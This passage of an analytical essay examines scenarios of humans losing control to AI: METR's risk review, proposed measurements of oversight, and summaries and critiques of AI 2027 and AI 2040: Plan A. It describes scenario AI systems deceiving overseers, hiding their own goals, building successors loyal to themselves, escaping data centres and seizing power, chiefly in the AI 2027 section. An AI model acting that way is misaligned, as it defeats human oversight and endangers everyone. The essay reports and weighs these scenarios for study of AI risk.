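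The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but that it was plausible they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If limited ability is the main reason for the low risk, the risk will rise as AI improves unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Davidson expects them to improve because he doubts that half-aligned AI would last, but METR's findings don't show whether he is right.

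### Measurements that could settle the question

People can still check much of what today's agents do. If AI became far better than any person at its job, people would probably lose the ability to understand its work before they lost the ability to watch or reverse it. A manager could watch every decision and reverse any of them but not know which ones to reverse. She would need other AI systems to advise her, and AISI's findings suggest that people can't assume those systems will be easy to monitor.

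Most of the evidence so far consists of one-time measurements, often from a single company. Repeating the same few measurements every year across many organisations would show whether people keep control as AI improves.

| Ability | What to measure each year | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See | Time from a serious incident to its discovery | About seven months for the January case at Anthropic |
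| Understand | Share of deliberately planted errors that supervisors catch | No figure in these studies |
| Correct | Interventions per hour of agents' work, and how often the same fault returns | 3.3 interventions per session at Anthropic in December 2025 |
| Replace | Time and cost of running a service without its AI in a drill | No figure in these studies |

How often people intervene is hard to interpret alone, because a fall could mean that AI is making fewer mistakes or that people have stopped noticing them. Planting errors would help distinguish the two. Suppose the freight company's four remaining dispatchers catch 45 of 50 planted mistakes this year but only 20 of 50 in five years. They would be losing control even if deliveries were more punctual than ever. Testing people who learned their jobs alongside AI would be important, since many of today's experienced programmers learned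 to code before agents could do it for them.

Steady results through several years of rapid progress would be strong evidence against the pessimists' view. If the pessimists are right, the drills might give the earliest warning, because they could reveal a dependence like the city's on its AI-run water supply long before anything went wrong.

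## How scenario authors weigh the arguments

Anyone who writes a year-by-year story of the future has to answer all three factual questions, even if the evidence doesn't settle them. They have to decide, for example, whether people have jobs and, if not, whether anyone supports them. The best-known stories come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its first scenario is a forecast that ends in either extinction or rule by a few people. Its second is a recommendation, and it ends happily. In that ending, hardly anyone has a job and AI controls the nuclear weapons.

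### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as an attempt to predict what would happen, and stressed that they weren't recommending it. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the whole draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people. They thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but that it would probably arrive after 2027.

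The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by January 2027, three times as fast. Over the rest of that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

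OpenBrain trains its AI to follow goals and rules it has written down, but it can't check whether the training worked. In autumn 2027, its researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of ten executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only about two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Engineers adjust the training until the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor behaves well and gives excellent advice, so officials let it run more and more of the government and armed forces. Most people lose their jobs, but the economy is booming and the state pays them generously, so few want to stop. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace treaty and together design the AI that will enforce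 it. By 2030, robots can run the economy without people, and AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

This scenario looks a lot like gradual disempowerment until the killing starts. Nobody uses force, each decision to delegate seems sensible, and people live well while they lose their influence. But unlike the freight company's AI, this one has their loss of influence as a goal.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. It isolates the copies of Agent-4 from each other, catches the system lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to older models whose written reasoning people can read, brings in outside alignment researchers, and gets its American rivals' compute so it can slow down without losing its lead. In 2028 it has a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. The committee lets elections go ahead and most people become rich, but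 no one could have forced it to allow either. The committee's power comes from successful alignment, much as Davidson would expect.

### Gradual loss as a stage on the way

Kokotajlo accepts much of the pessimists' argument about work. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that governments would have less reason to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed". But he ranked this fourth among five dangers, behind loss of control over AI, concentration of power and a third world war, and ahead of misuse by terrorists and criminals.

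The ranking makes sense if AI develops as fast as he expects. The freight company lost its dispatchers over many years, whereas OpenBrain goes from useful assistants to superintelligence in about one, which gives institutions little time to drift. If the superintelligence has its own goals, it can take over, and if it is obedient, whoever commands it can rule. A future in which obedient AI leaves everyone powerless is therefore very unlikely. It would be much more likely if the same progress took 20 years.

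So far, events have moved somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about a year later than in the story. *AI 2027* also describes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. The payroll data on young workers show a milder effect in the same direction.

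His team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI automates AI research and cover about a year. Players act as they think the person or organisation they represent would. American companies usually race each other and China, and the president fights the companies for control. The public gets very angry but rarely achieves much. Leaders often change their minds after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, but usually too late. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors, and the chief executives told them to go faster.

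These games can't show how likely a takeover is, because the person who plays the AI decides whether it is aligned. They also start too late to fairly test the view that societies will push back, since voters get at most one election and no time to build a movement. They do suggest that people who know the subject well expect leaders to keep handing over decisions to AI under pressure from rivals, even after warnings.

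### The agreement in AI 2040

The slowdown ending wasn't meant as advice. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compares it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In July 2026, the team that wrote the ending, with some changes in membership, published its recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project; Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). The team doesn't expect anyone to follow the plan, but its account of what would happen if people did is meant as a prediction.

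In the story, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Otherwise, it would have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the deal:

- Governments ban intelligence explosions, in which AI does the research that makes AI better and progress keeps accelerating.
- Companies publish how they train their AI, though what customers do with it stays private.
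- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the compute they have built since they signed it.

The last principle addresses a problem that the others create, which Davidson calls "dry tinder". Chips would pile up during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down after ten years, a new race could go much faster than the one the deal had prevented. The plan would either give each country a way to switch off the other's new data centres or place them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the buildings without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war.

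Neither side would have to trust the other. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design or make AI chips and that most existing chips are in enormous data centres. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Each country would move these chips to licensed sites and let in the other's auditors.

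The team estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan has a deadline. Alexander adds that arms treaties don't last forever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A 50-year slowdown might be safer if it held, but he doesn't expect it to.

### A country where 8% of people work

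AI reaches the level of the best human experts in nearly every profession in the mid-2030s, and both countries then stop making it more capable for several years. Companies keep making more of it, though, and Kokotajlo describes this as a population of workers that doubles once or twice a year. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the number of permits for compute and robots.

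In Kokotajlo's optimistic scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Like Ozimek and Imas, he expects some jobs to survive because customers want a person to do them, but he thinks there will be very few. He treats mass job loss as a consequence of the technology even with good policy, so his view on whether human work is still needed is almost the same as the pessimists'.

People live on a citizen's dividend, which the government funds by selling the permits. Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for an enormous fall in prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* (2026) gives different figures for the same scenario: $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

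Alexander's figures are hard to reconcile with the limit on growth. From 2033 to 2035 the dividend grows 64-fold, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold. The dividend's share of the economy would therefore have to rise 16-fold, for example from 5% to 80%. The figures could still be consistent if the prices of things people buy fell much faster than other prices, or if the dividend started as a very small share of the economy.

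Benzinga reports that the American government would also pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which has its own boom. The payment would rise to $10,000 by 2035, about a hundredth of what an American would get. This could greatly improve living standards for someone in Nigeria or Peru, but it could also greatly reduce her relative power, since her income would depend on a government she can't vote out.

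Americans could at least vote, but their government would be a rentier state, funded by permit fees and hardly dependent on their work. Oil money has rarely destroyed established democracies, but politicians could still cut the dividend, as Alaska's governor did.

Kokotajlo answers that the dividend itself spreads financial power, and that honest AI advisers would make it easier for voters to see through propaganda and notice when they were losing influence. He adds that if companies had to publish their training methods, they couldn't secretly make their AI loyal to a president or a chief executive. He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans his team considered, not that these measures are enough or that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

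The plan could also give people a public investment fund or company shares in each citizen's name, which Epoch AI argues would give them more control than a basic income. Epoch AI also considers giving citizens devices that let them switch off the machines they own. Using these devices would be a little like going on strike, if enough people did it at the same time.

### The handover around 2040

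During the pause, AI works on aligning AI. At first, people assume it may be misaligned, so they rely on containing it. Systems from rival companies watch each other, and the connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying an AI over the network would take decades. Researchers then improve the training until the AI is honest as far as anyone can tell, and have billions of copies work on making that honesty reliable.

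Time matters because safer methods can be less efficient. Kokotajlo supposes that AI that thinks in a form people can't read might be five times more efficient. A company in a race could hardly turn that down unless its rivals were under the same restrictions.

Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, they give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI gets the final say over the ultimate means of force, including nuclear weapons, while elected politicians and China's leaders still set ordinary policy. If a president tried to launch the missiles for no reason or as part of a coup, the AI would refuse. Alexander reasons that by then, the remaining dangers would come from misaligned humans.

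The scenario moves on to superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story going. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI advises it. Before the handover, people can also extend the pause as long as alignment remains unsolved.

Of the four abilities that make up control, people would still have the ability to see what the AI did and perhaps, with help from other AI systems, to understand it. They would find it very hard to correct the AI or replace it against its will. An AI that can stop a dictator from taking back the weapons can also stop a majority that has changed its mind. The plan tries to provide the evidence of deep alignment that Davidson asks for, but it offers less to someone who values self-government for its own sake.

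### What critics made of the plan

Nearly everyone agrees that the plan is unlikely, including its authors. They put the chance that governments will follow it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. In AI Futures Project's announcement, they call it "plausible enough to aim for". The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, at first thought that too many improbable things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was and that the plan was still the best one available.

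One critic of the plan couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres on their land, where the United States could easily strike them. Others expect China to reject any deal that keeps America ahead. Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until a crisis, and points to the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020. He doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to take it seriously.

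Many critics reject the plan's premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he didn't know where to start, and said people are deeply divided over whether superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was more sympathetic, but he also thinks people's views of the plan depend on what they expect from AI. He thinks the critics are right if AI is a normal technology. If superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, he considers the plan naive but the alternatives "naive squared". Since he doesn't know which is true, he suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown more acceptable.

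The writer Ramez Naam grants that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but he thinks its controls on computing and research would violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy, and calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies by distinguishing what a rule forbids from what governments do to enforce it. A ban on cocaine leads to drug raids and street searches, whereas this plan would make data centres that train AI publish basic information and prove what code they are running. Kokotajlo is frustrated by readers who think he wants a global regulator, since under the plan each country would regulate its own companies.

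A reader commenting under the announcement points out a bigger gap in the scenario, which doesn't consider nationalization. If voters are frightened of AI and angry with the companies, a politician could promise to take the companies over, and American law might allow it. This would greatly affect who ends up in charge, because a government that owned the AI would control both the permits and the machines.

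Some critics think the plan would fail to achieve its own goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects people and AI working together on alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He hopes that trying the plan would produce enough frightening evidence to make leaders shut down AI development. Kokotajlo respects that option but worries that a shutdown wouldn't survive a change of president, whereas the plan is supposed to be finished before the political will runs out.

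Many readers also found the ending disturbing. In it, superintelligence helps people decide how to divide up the galaxies. Kokotajlo half regrets including it, but thinks people need to face what advanced AI could lead to. He told 80,000 Hours that living through the 2030s of his scenario would be "very bewildering and scary", even though everyone would feel rich.

Few of the published objections treat the handover itself as disempowerment. The closest comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the plan before publication and would prefer a slower handover. Mowshowitz agrees, and says the team would too. But the plan would meet at least part of Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment, because people would give up authority over some very important matters and probably couldn't get it back. Whether it met the rest would depend on how much the "policy layer"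 still decided once superintelligence was advising everyone in it.

### Slower and more mixed futures

Automation could also take longer without anyone planning it. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote the essays on the intelligence curse, published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in early 2025, a single, deliberately specific story of what might happen if existing trends continued. AI takes over office work well before robots take over physical work, and there is no sudden coup by machines. In a world like that, electricians and builders could still threaten a strike years after programmers had lost that ability. They might use that time to win legal protection for everyone, or to vote for lower taxes on their own rising wages. Anthropic's most extreme economic scenario has a similar split between office and manual work.

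The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published five scenarios with alternative endings rather than predicting one. They include a future in which progress stalls after companies find that AI needs a lot of customisation, security checks and staff training before it is useful, investors lose patience, and the money for ever-larger training facilities runs out. By December 2026, that slump hadn't come, and AI had become far more capable. The part about companies was closer to what happened, since the share reporting any effect of AI on profits hadn't risen in McKinsey's latest survey.

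Kokotajlo thinks that if AI stopped improving today, people would still spend 20 years finding uses for the existing systems, with effects comparable to the internet's. A change of that size could put millions of people out of work. But most human work would still be needed, so governments and companies would still depend on people, and anyone who thought their AI adviser was wrong could find a human expert able to check.

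### Why the probabilities can't be compared

Researchers have given numerical estimates for several of these outcomes, but they are estimating different things, so ranking them from optimist to pessimist would be misleading.

| Who | Estimate | What would have to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duvenaud | 70% to 80% | By 2100, the destruction of almost everything he values, even if people are still alive |
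| Kokotajlo | More than 50% | AI turns on people, if development continues under current conditions |
| Kokotajlo's team | 5% to 20% | Governments carry out Plan A or something like it |
| Kokotajlo | About 15% | Total catastrophe, if governments carry out Plan A |
| Matthew Barnett | About 33%, or 67% | Human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, or within 100 |
| Davidson | A tenth as likely as the alternatives | Everyone loses power even though AI is technically aligned |

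In one possible future, AI does all the work and makes all the important decisions in 2060, wages are close to zero, and people live comfortably on dividends that no one tries to take away. Barnett's longer-term prediction about wages would have come true, though he might be quite happy with the result. Kokotajlo's prediction that AI would turn on people would have been wrong. Duvenaud would have to decide whether this future kept enough of what he values. Two of them could therefore expect the same future and still give very different probabilities of a bad outcome.

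Some of the estimates are also conditional. The 15% applies only if governments carry out Plan A, which the team thinks they probably won't. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 60%, an invented figure. If the plan has a 10% chance of happening, the overall risk is 55.5% (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 60%). If the plan's chance doubles to 20%, the overall risk falls to 51%. Quoting only the 15% would make Kokotajlo sound like an optimist, but he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

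Even when two people estimate the same event under the same conditions, their numbers are judgements. No other species has automated its own economy, so there is no record of similar cases to draw on. An average of these estimates would therefore mean very little, and a reader can learn more from the reasons behind them.

### What a story can test

A detailed story can show whether the steps of a plan fit together. AI Futures Project calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policy proposals would fail it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, explains that a plan nobody has worked through concretely is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. He wants people to write similar scenarios for competing plans, so that readers can compare them.

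The dry tinder problem is a good example, because the danger of a slowdown becomes clear only when someone asks how many chips there will be in 2036 and what happens if the deal ends that year. Another problem came up in roughly two games of the tabletop exercises, where governments restricted compute for several years but didn't open up the research. They made little progress on alignment, then a new administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AI took over.

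Taxing AI companies to pay everyone a dividend is also harder to propose in a story, because the author has to explain who collects the tax once the police are robots, why the owners don't move abroad, and what citizens can do if the payment doesn't arrive one year. A story that skips these questions doesn't address the pessimists' arguments, however rich its characters are.

A story can be consistent and still be very unlikely. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones worked, the whole plan has a 35% chance. Each added detail makes the story a little less probable, even though it also makes it easier to picture. This applies equally to pessimistic stories. *AI 2027* depends on a close race, a hidden flaw in the training and a committee that votes the wrong way by six to four.

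The low odds of one exact story are only weak evidence against a plan, though, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. If each of the ten steps had a backup that worked half the time, the chance of success at each step would rise to 95% and the chance for the whole plan to 60%. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's co-authors, argues that the plan would still help if governments carried it out only partly or badly. If he is right, Hobbhahn's first objection is much weaker.

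How a scenario ends also depends on its author's assumptions. A scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a year will rarely end with people slowly losing influence over decades, and one in which progress stalls won't end with robots that can replace the army. Both can be internally consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which to believe.

Past accuracy makes these scenarios slightly more credible. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things, and Mowshowitz calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. But the *AI 2027* forecast for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends in compute and test scores, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors warned that they were much less certain about later years. A correct forecast of how fast AI learns to program is weak evidence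 about whether a government in 2035 would keep paying citizens it didn't need.

### The three factual questions in each scenario

In all of these scenarios where AI keeps improving quickly, most human work disappears. The scenarios differ much more on who controls the AI, which largely determines what happens to everyone else.

| Scenario | Type | Is human work still needed? | Do governments serve people they don't need? | Do people keep control of what they delegate? |
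| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Forecast | No, within a few years | Yes, until AI kills nearly everyone | No, the AI only seems loyal |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | More hopeful branch of the forecast | No, within a few years | Yes, because the committee allows it | Only the committee does |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation with predicted effects | Hardly, with 8% of Americans in work by 2036–37 | Yes, through the dividend | Yes until about 2040, then they keep policy but give up force |
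| *A History of the Future* | What-if based on existing trends | Less and less, starting with office work | Physical workers keep some leverage for longer | No sudden loss of control |
| Stalled progress | What-if | Yes, for most jobs | Governments still need most people | Mostly, because people can still check the work |
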